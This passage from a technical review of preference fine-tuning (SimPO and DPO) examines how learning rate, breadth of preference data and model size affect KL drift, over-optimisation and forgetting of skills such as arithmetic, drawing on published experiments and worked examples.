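The clearest evidence about the learning rate in SimPO came after users complained that a released model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct had become worse at tests such as GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). Meng and colleagues responded by training the same starting model at different rates and testing each version on GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples. The table below shows their results and the divergence that the Fisher formula predicts relative to the lowest rate.

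| Peak learning rate | Predicted KL (lowest rate = 1) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.6 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ (released model) | 6.3 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The model trained at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ achieved two thirds of the released model's improvement in chat and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the rate to $10^{-6}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by another 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by a further 19.6 and MMLU by a further 7.4. Meng and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting" and describe a trade-off between chat and other benchmarks.

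These results support the idea that a low rate protects earlier skills, but they also show that a small rate can still cause forgetting. The rate of $10^{-6}$ is at the top of the range that Meng and colleagues searched, and they chose it for this model. A developer who followed their example would have used a small learning rate, broad data and a capable model, and the model would still have lost a quarter of its arithmetic score. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, kept its arithmetic score at all three rates that Meng and colleagues tried on it, from $6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the learning rate at which forgetting begins depends on the model.

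The drop in arithmetic performance does not closely track the predicted divergence. From the lowest learning rate to the highest, the predicted divergence rises about sixfold, while the drop on GSM8K grows from 0.6 to 21.1 points. The drop at the lowest rate may be chance, so the exact ratio means little, but the pattern looks more like a threshold than a constant drop per nat. Measuring the divergence of the three models would help to tell whether the formula is wrong or whether arithmetic performance stays stable until drift reaches a certain level and then falls quickly.

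The table shows no sign of over-optimisation, since the chat score rises with the learning rate throughout. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the highest rate and missed the forgetting.

SimPO's developers warn users of their code that a still higher rate, such as $10^{-5}$, can produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive answers, and they recommend trying $3 \times 10^{-7}$, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. A rate of $10^{-5}$ allows the parameters to move ten times as far as $10^{-6}$ does, so the Fisher formula would predict a hundredfold increase in divergence. However, changes that large are probably far outside the range where the formula holds.

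### Over-optimisation in a smaller model

Çağatan and Akgün tested SimPO on a weaker model and an easier task, where they expected it to be less stable. They trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. They chose a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ because it was known to work for DPO, and tried target margins from 0 to 2.

All the SimPO runs at this rate over-optimised, and larger margins made the problem worse. Çağatan and Akgün point to extreme falls in the probability of the answers in the data, which also accompany over-optimisation in DPO. SimPO performed much better at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and they conclude that the learning rate can act as an anchor for methods without a reference model. For the same number of steps, the Fisher formula predicts 25 times less divergence at the lower rate.

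This is better evidence on over-optimisation than the Llama results, which mainly concern forgetting. It also suggests that a reference model can make a higher rate usable, since DPO was meant to work at the rate where SimPO failed. But SimPO also divides by length and has a different $\beta$, so the comparison does not isolate the reference model's effect. Each setting had only one run, and a fall in probability is an indirect sign of worse summaries.

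The same learning rate can have different effects. At $10^{-6}$, the 8B Llama model improved at chat but forgot arithmetic, while Pythia-1B over-optimised on summaries. Çağatan and Akgün attribute SimPO's offline stability to a combination of learning rate, margin and model capacity. They doubt that a low learning rate fully explains it, because one SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO.

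### Evidence from DPO experiments

DPO experiments can help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the loss. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and also with twice the $\beta$ and half the rate. These rates are much higher than SimPO's because the runs used plain gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not rescale the gradient, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model.

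The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. DPO's loss depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the gap between the two answers, so equal losses mean that the run with half the $\beta$ had roughly twice the gap. If the divergence grows with the square of the movement, it should differ by a factor of four, not far from the observed three. On HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the divergences of a similar pair of runs differed by a factor of about ten. The two UltraFeedback models also differed by about 14 percentage points in their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Developers who monitor only the loss can therefore miss large differences in both drift and quality.

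Because Kruzhilov changed $\beta$ along with the learning rate, these pairs do not measure the effect of the rate alone. The two are hard to separate because $\beta$ also affects the strength of the gradient. In another of his experiments, which kept the learning rate fixed, divergence was highest at a $\beta$ of 0.002 and lower on either side. At very small values, the gradient was so weak that the policy hardly moved and learned very little. Low divergence is therefore a good sign only if the policy has also improved.

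The learning rate still needs to be chosen carefully when there is a reference model. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the worst DPO settings left their four-billion-parameter model worse at chat than before preference training. The best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. The best rate for chat was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while the best rate for a group of fixed tests, including arithmetic, common sense and truthfulness, was $2 \times 10^{-6}$. This is the reverse of the trade-off that Meng and colleagues found with Llama 3. Mahadik and colleagues trained only once with each combination of settings, and their fixed tests cover a wider range of skills than those of Meng and colleagues, but their results count against a general rule that low rates protect old skills at the expense of chat.

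The learning rate may matter less on narrow tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which DPO trained a small model to recognise paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred answer. The learning rate had little effect, and the lowest one tried, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, was slightly better than the others, though it is five times SimPO's highest rate. Because the preferred answer in this task is the correct one, there is less room for over-optimisation than when preferences are judgements about chat.

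Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared SimPO with DPO and a length-normalised version of DPO under varying settings, on data unlike the training data. The three performed similarly at their best settings. This suggests that a well-tuned run can omit the reference model from the loss, but the result is less informative for developers who cannot search for the best settings.

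Developers also can't safely copy a good learning rate from one dataset to another. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced their main preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with UltraFeedback, the combinations that had worked best for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became the worst of the nine they compared. For some models, the highest rate in the shared grid, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, worked best on UltraFeedback. The length of the runs may be one reason. The checkpoints they describe as 30% of the way through suggest that training took about 2,000 steps on the first dataset and about 480 on UltraFeedback. At the same rate and with the same schedule, the weights could move only about a quarter as far on UltraFeedback, so a higher rate would partly make up for the shorter run. The datasets also differ in content, which may matter just as much.

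## Broad preference datasets

The second factor in the SimPO paper is a preference dataset that covers "diverse domains and tasks". This describes the breadth of the prompts, which might range over cooking, code and history. Theoretical work on offline training mostly studies the coverage of answers instead. A dataset can have one without the other. For example, a million varied prompts may come with only short, polite answers, which offer no evidence of how people would judge long or rude ones.

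### How varied prompts could limit drift

All prompts share the same weights, so a training step on one pair also changes the policy's answers to every other prompt. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on pair $i$. After a small step of plain gradient descent on a batch of $n$ pairs at learning rate $\eta$, the loss on any pair $j$ changes by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_j \cdot g_i$$

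A pair lowers the loss on pair $j$ if its gradient points the same way as $g_j$, and raises it if its gradient points the opposite way. If the data contain only casual conversation, no term in the sum opposes a step that makes conversation slightly better and arithmetic much worse. Arithmetic pairs with correct preferred answers would add terms that oppose such a step.

Under Adam, a weight moves much less if its gradient keeps changing sign. Varied prompts should make sign changes more frequent, because an update that suits one task often does not suit the next.

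This cancellation works only on pressures that differ between tasks. If judges favour longer answers to every kind of question, adding more subjects won't stop training from pushing the policy towards length. In SimPO's two Instruct setups, a single reward model, PairRM, chose the best and worst answers to all the prompts. Any fault in PairRM that did not depend on the subject would have pushed the policy in the same direction throughout training. Varied prompts are therefore a more plausible safeguard against forgetting than against over-optimisation.

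### The coverage coefficient

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the process that produced the data. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy is the largest ratio of policy probability to data probability:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient limits how much larger a learned reward's average error can be on the policy's answers than on the answers in the data. A policy with a coefficient of 10 gives no answer more than ten times as often as the data do, so the average error on its answers is at most ten times as large. Without such a limit, the policy could give mostly the answers on which the reward is most wrong, even if the average error on the data is small.

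In the three-answer example, suppose the data come from the reference model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The policy that gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a coefficient of 1.33. A policy that always answers C has the highest possible coefficient, 10.

Covering one good policy is much easier than covering all policies. If the data contain only A and B, in equal numbers, the policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 2. Any policy that sometimes answers C has an infinite coefficient, because C never appears in the data. To cover every policy well, the data must not make any possible answer too rare. But with $N$ possible answers, at least one has a data probability of $1/N$ or less, so the worst coefficient is at least $N$. For ten-token answers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $N$ is $10^{50}$. No preference dataset can keep the coefficient low for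 every policy, so offline training has to rely on the model generalising from the answers in the data to others.

### What offline methods need and what a KL constraint supplies

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to compare DPO with online RLHF. They assume that the data come from the reference model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error, on those data, of the reward that a DPO policy implies. If the data cover all policies with a coefficient of at most $C_{\text{all}}$, the DPO policy falls short of the optimum of the penalised objective by at most a constant times $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the data do not cover some policies, DPO has no guarantee, and a policy can have a small error on the data but an infinite divergence from the reference model.

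The proof uses three answers, of which the reference model gives only the first two. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and take a policy whose implied reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both of those answers. Since DPO's reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, each answer's probability is $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times what it should be. The rest of the probability has to go somewhere, and only the third answer is left:

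$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

With a reward error of 0.1 and $\beta = 1$, the unseen answer gets 9.5% of the probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gets 63%, and with $\beta = 0.01$, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, it gets more than 99.99%. The divergence is infinite in all three cases because the reference model never gives that answer. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so its divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

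Online RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is bounded. The policy that maximises the penalised objective must score at least as well as the reference model itself, which has a divergence of zero. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The data then need to cover only the policies within that divergence. The shortfall has the same form as for DPO, but with the coefficient for this smaller group in place of $C_{\text{all}}$. In this theory, the explicit penalty makes up for missing coverage by keeping the policy away from answers the data provide little information about.

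Song and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can be weak, because a modest divergence still allows large probability ratios. For example, a policy within 2 nats of the reference model can give an answer half the time when the reference model gave it less than 1% of the time. They conjecture that covering a single good policy is not enough for KL-penalised RLHF. Earlier theoretical work needed only single-policy coverage because its algorithm assumed low rewards where data are scarce, but that algorithm requires too much computation to run on language models.

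HyPO is a hybrid method built to test the theory. At each step, it computes DPO's loss on stored preference pairs and adds a multiple of the KL divergence, estimated from new answers sampled from the current policy. The new answers need no labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The table shows the results for summarising Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

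| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller DPO model diverged by at least 0.85 nats per token. The penalty reduced the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and it improved the summaries. This is direct evidence that an explicit penalty can help even when the offline loss already contains a reference model. A lower learning rate might also have reduced DPO's divergence.

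The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. On GSM8K, HyPO scored 73.8% and DPO 73.6%, both about a point below the starting model, so the penalty did little for arithmetic.

### When the third answer is missing from the data

Suppose labellers compare only A and B in the three-answer example and always prefer A. Training could end with a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.0001 and 0.9799. This policy ranks the pair correctly, since A is 200 times as probable as B, but it almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. Its divergence from the reference model is about 2.2 nats.

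For one-token answers, the DPO and SimPO losses on this pair depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy with probabilities of 0.8955, 0.0045 and 0.10 therefore has the same loss, although it mostly gives the preferred answer and has a divergence of only 0.6 nats.

Which of the two policies training approaches depends on how the answers share weights. With a separate logit for each answer, training on "A beats B" raises A's logit, lowers B's and can only make C less probable. Language models don't store a separate number for each answer. Suppose instead that the policy relies on a single feature, such as warmth of tone, which has a value of 0 for B, 1 for A and 2 for C. Training on the pair increases the weight on warmth. An increase of $s$ multiplies A's odds against B by $e^s$, and C's odds against B by $e^{2s}$. With $\beta = 1$ for DPO, training follows this path:

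| Increase in weight $s$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 5.3 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 2.16 |

The loss falls throughout, but A's probability peaks at 51% and then declines as C takes over. If C is a gushing reply that readers would dislike, this is over-optimisation. A low learning rate or a short run could stop training near the peak, but the loss doesn't show where the peak is.

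Adding a second comparison, in which A beats C, changes the policy that SimPO converges to. The gap in log-probability is $s$ for "A beats B" and $1.5 - s$ for "A beats C", so increasing the weight on warmth widens the first gap and narrows the second. If both pairs appear equally often, the loss is lowest when the gaps are equal, at $s \approx 0.75$, whatever the values of $\beta$ and the target margin. Longer training takes the policy no further than 0.13 nats from the reference model. SimPO's loss doesn't use a reference model, so this limit comes entirely from the data.

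A more flexible model might not have this conflict. If it could lower C's logit without changing A's, it could satisfy both pairs, and training indefinitely would drive A's probability to 1, at a divergence of 0.80 nats. The second comparison would still keep the policy away from C.

### Likelihood displacement

A's drop from 0.45 to 0.02 is an example of *likelihood displacement*, in which preferred answers become less probable while the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

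In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts. At its lowest point, the preferred token's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

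The cause is the one in the warmth example. A language model computes the logit of each token $z$ as the product of a hidden vector and a vector $W_z$ that belongs to the token. Training on one pair moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Apart from a term common to all other tokens, the log-probability of $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

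If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings, most of what they share cancels in the difference. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token, and a third token can match that direction better than the preferred token does.

This analysis assumes infinitely small training steps, so a low learning rate does not remove the problem. Razin and colleagues also show that adding training pairs can increase the displacement, even when the preferences on the new prompts differ from those on the original prompt.

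For longer answers, they score each pair by how similar its two answers look to the model. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" reports results for models trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The groups differed in their CHES scores, which measure how similarly a model represents the two answers in a pair. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. UltraFeedback's varied prompts therefore did not prevent preferred answers from losing probability when the two answers were similar.

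The effect was most harmful in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to each request, and an automatic judge preferred refusals to other answers. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The results on held-out prompts were similar.

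Changing the data prevented this. When a diverse set of other models wrote the answers to the same requests and humans labelled them, training caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. This comes close to a test of answer coverage alone, because the prompts stayed the same, but the source of the labels also changed. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented both problems. That subset was much smaller and its answers all came from the model being trained, so the contrast between the two answers in a pair may matter more than the range of answers in the dataset.

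### Rare answers and unlucky labels

An answer can appear in the data and still be poorly covered, because a few labels are an unreliable guide to its quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer A's reward is higher than answer C's by 1, labellers still prefer C in 27% of comparisons. The data may contain only one comparison involving C, and it may be one of those that C won.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two resulting failures. A rare bad answer may win by luck, so the policy learns to give it often, or a rare good answer may lose by luck, so the policy abandons it. They prove that DPO and SimPO are vulnerable to both. Their examples have three answers with true rewards between 0 and 1. For any dataset of at least two pairs, and any $\beta$ and target margin, there are cases in which the policy gives up more than 0.15 in average reward with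 a probability of at least 9.9%, even though the best answers make up more than half the data. In a second set of cases, the starting model is already the best available policy, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1.

These policies stay close to the starting model because the proofs limit each answer's logit to a range of 1. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probabilities, every allowed policy lies within about 0.12 nats of it. Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that over-optimisation can occur even when the divergence is small. They also consider their result more realistic than that of Song and colleagues, which they say relies on events whose probability approaches zero. Their own proofs concern the worst cases among tiny problems, so they don't show how often a language model trained on tens of thousands of pairs would fail this way.

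The argument is right that varied prompts have a drawback. A developer who can afford 60,000 comparisons could collect one for each of 60,000 prompts, or ten for each of 6,000. The first dataset covers more subjects, while the second gives better evidence about the answers to each prompt. Collecting one comparison per prompt works only if the model can combine evidence from similar prompts.

As a remedy, Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method that combines a more cautious objective with gradual changes to the labels of untrustworthy pairs, which shrink those pairs' gradients. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. It also kept or improved performance on GSM8K, whereas DPO and SimPO sometimes lowered it considerably.

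### Answers from the starting model

Developers can improve coverage by generating the answers with the model they are about to train. The policy and the data then have the same distribution at the start of training, so the coverage coefficient starts at 1 and rises as the policy changes.

Meng and colleagues did this in their Instruct setups, with five samples for each prompt. In the three-answer example, C would appear among the five samples 41% of the time. An exploit that the starting model produces once in 10,000 answers would appear in only 0.05% of such sets, but that is still about 30 times over 60,000 varied prompts. Having the exploit in the data helps only if the judge, PairRM, rates it poorly. If PairRM rates it highly, it enters the data as a preferred answer, and training makes it more common.

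In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained policies online and offline with the same loss on four tasks. Online training gave better results at the same KL divergence. In their tests, coverage did not convincingly account for the gap, which casts doubt on the usual explanation that online data work better because they come from a series of changing policies and so are more diverse. Offline training did improve when the answers came from a distribution close to the starting model, so closeness to the policy may matter more than diversity.

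Samples from the starting model also become outdated as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical lower bound on the number of comparisons that any offline method needs if it samples only from this model. This bound grows with a generalised coverage coefficient and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. If developers instead sample new answers after each update, and the batches are large enough, every update improves coverage for the next one. Similarly, in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on answers from the initial policy was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at every epoch reduced it substantially. Those experiments did not use preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about SimPO.

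The refusal experiment shows that training on answers from the starting model can even be harmful. A model that already behaves consistently tends to produce two similar answers, and such pairs cause the most displacement. SimPO uses the best and worst of five answers, which probably differ more than two random samples would.

### Experiments that vary breadth

Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts in all four main setups, so they never varied breadth on its own. The Base and Instruct setups differed in both answers and starting models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data. UltraFeedback's breadth is also debatable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) classes it as a helpfulness dataset and calls two others general-purpose. Even with the variety UltraFeedback has, the released Llama 3 model lost a quarter of its arithmetic score.

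*When Data is the Algorithm* comes closer to testing breadth. It runs DPO on five datasets, one containing only code, and evaluates two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on general benchmarks and programming. But the datasets differ in much more than breadth, so a difference in scores could have several causes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) has tighter controls, but it varies quality rather than breadth. It compares six modified versions of UltraFeedback and finds that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. Replacing only the rejected answers, to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

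The Pythia-1B model in which Çağatan and Akgün saw over-optimisation was trained on a single summarisation task and was much smaller than the models in the SimPO paper, so either the narrow training data or the small size could explain the result. The DPO runs by Song and colleagues on the same kind of task are not evidence that size alone protects a policy, since the 2.8B model drifted further than the 1.4B one.

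A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that varied only the breadth of preference data. Such an experiment could train the same model on equally large sets of preference pairs, one drawn from a single subject and the other from many, with the same answer generator and judge for both. Repeating it with answers from the starting model and from other models would separate the effect of varied prompts from that of answer coverage. Researchers would also need to measure the divergence on prompts outside the narrow subject, where the forgetting would probably occur.

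Online training results suggest that varied prompts are not always necessary. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, sampling answers from the current policy and rewarding only correct ones. Performance on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts caused substantial forgetting. This result may not extend to preference fine-tuning, because a correctness check is much harder to exploit than a judgement about which of two chat replies is better.

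## Retention of earlier skills in large models

The last of the three factors in the SimPO paper is the robustness of language models, which Meng and colleagues describe as the ability to learn from new data without forgetting. This could mean that a given amount of training changes a model's answers only slightly, or that old skills survive even when the answers change a good deal. The argument for dropping the penalty needs the first meaning, because the KL divergence stays low only if the answers change little, but benchmark scores mostly test the second.

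A large model might keep its skills for several reasons. It may store them redundantly, or fine-tuning may change only a small share of its weights. The training answers may also already be likely under the model, so that learning them requires little change.

### Knowledge and arithmetic after preference training

Meng and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks on their models before and after preference training. The table shows the MMLU and GSM8K scores as percentages. Each prompt included five worked examples.

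| Setup | MMLU, start | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, SimPO | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 60.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 64.9 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. Arithmetic scores fell much more, and with Llama-3-Instruct both methods lowered the GSM8K score by over a quarter. DPO's reference model did not prevent the decline. The two methods differed by 0.9 points in that setup, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems, which is too few to favour either.

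The reference model may have helped in other setups. With Llama-3-Base, DPO lost 7.7 points on GSM8K and SimPO lost 14.8. With Mistral-Instruct, DPO lost almost nothing and SimPO lost 5.2. But Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a lower rate could also explain these differences. Their results for other losses suggest that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve GSM8K accuracy. Four methods kept Llama-3-Instruct above 64%, and all four omit the reference model but add a supervised loss on the preferred answers. R-DPO, a version of DPO that discourages long answers, uses a reference model and had the lowest score, 43.9%.

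Averages over several benchmarks can hide such losses. SimPO raised the average score of Llama-3-Base from 62.3% to 63.4% despite the loss in arithmetic, which was nearly offset by a gain of 14.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data contain prompts similar to those in the benchmarks that improved. If so, the gains come from training on related material and are weak evidence of robustness.

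Suggested explanations for the loss of arithmetic skill include the choice of dataset, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. Another may be the use of pairs in which a single token determines which answer is preferred, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Such similar answers are prone to the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

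How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on the test. Meng and colleagues later retrained Llama-3-Instruct on preference labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. With five worked examples in the prompt, this version lost about half a point on MMLU and 13.0 points on GSM8K. Without examples, the released model lost 6.8 and 21.1 points. They are probably the same model, since both scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how it responds to questions without them. The two test suites may differ in other ways, but arithmetic scores fell sharply in both, so test format is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

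### Llama 3 and Gemma 2

Meng and colleagues then applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They built the preference data as they had for the retrained Llama model. The starting model answered UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM ranked the answers. The table shows scores in per cent. This time, the prompts for GSM8K and MMLU included no worked examples.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
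|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Gemma gained 19.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and kept its arithmetic score, unlike Llama at the same rate. The models have 9 and 8 billion parameters, and both sets of prompts came from UltraFeedback, so neither model size nor prompt breadth can explain the contrast. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but do not identify it. Gemma might also start to lose earlier skills at a rate above $10^{-6}$, the highest they tried.

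Gemma may have drifted less than Llama during training, or it may have drifted as far and kept its skills anyway. The lengths of its answers hint at the second explanation. Meng, Xia and Chen report in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that SimPO made the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers 17% longer on average and its GSM8K answers 14% shorter. Training therefore changed how Gemma answers arithmetic problems without making it worse at them. Measuring the KL divergence of both models would show which explanation is correct.

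Developers need to test each new model's robustness, because no one could have predicted from what was known beforehand which of the two models would lose its arithmetic skills.

### Model size and redundancy

Redundancy is the most intuitive reason to expect large models to forget less, since a larger model has room for more ways to perform the same skill. If a model has two ways to solve a sum, and training independently breaks each with a probability of 10%, the model loses the skill only 1% of the time.

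A larger model also has more directions in which its weights can move. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.00001 for 8 billion weights. A step that improved chat would hardly affect arithmetic if the gradients for the two tasks pointed in random directions, but they don't, because the model uses the same layers to read questions and compose answers in both. For the same reason, training can damage several copies of a skill at once.

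The idea that scale protects earlier skills predates SimPO. Shenfeld and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Ramasesh and colleagues, with showing that models forget less when they are larger or pretrained on more data, but they still describe forgetting as a persistent obstacle.

The SimPO experiments cannot test the effect of size, since all the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Retaining by Doing* allows a rough comparison. It reports supervised fine-tuning on three tasks, using training answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The tasks were following precise instructions (the IFEval benchmark), MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Average accuracy on the other tasks then fell by 24 to 29 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 28 to 39 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen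 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had losses similar to each other, between 6 and 30 points depending on the task.

The larger models forgot this much even though they trained at a learning rate 20 times lower. They may have started with higher scores and so had more to lose, which means size may still give some protection. But at 8 billion parameters, any such protection was too weak to prevent severe forgetting.

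### Sparse weight updates

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes were spread across nearly all layers. In one model family, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes fewer weights.

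The paper's own data include a likely counterexample to the idea that changing few weights preserves earlier skills. SimPO left 86.5% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged, and a model of the same name lost 18 points on GSM8K. The other 13.5% is about a billion weights, and changing that many is evidently enough to damage arithmetic.

Rounding probably explains much of the sparsity. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 to round to a new value. At SimPO's highest learning rate, a weight whose gradient changes sign at random typically moves by about 0.000013 over the whole run, and rounding erases the change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the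 sparsity disappeared. Sparse updates are therefore better understood as a result of small weight changes than as a separate protection.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty causes the sparsity. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The similarity of the training answers to the model's own seemed to matter far more, as DPO on dissimilar answers left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. Some of these comparisons use published models with different training recipes, so learning rate or length of training may have contributed.

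### Training on answers that are already likely

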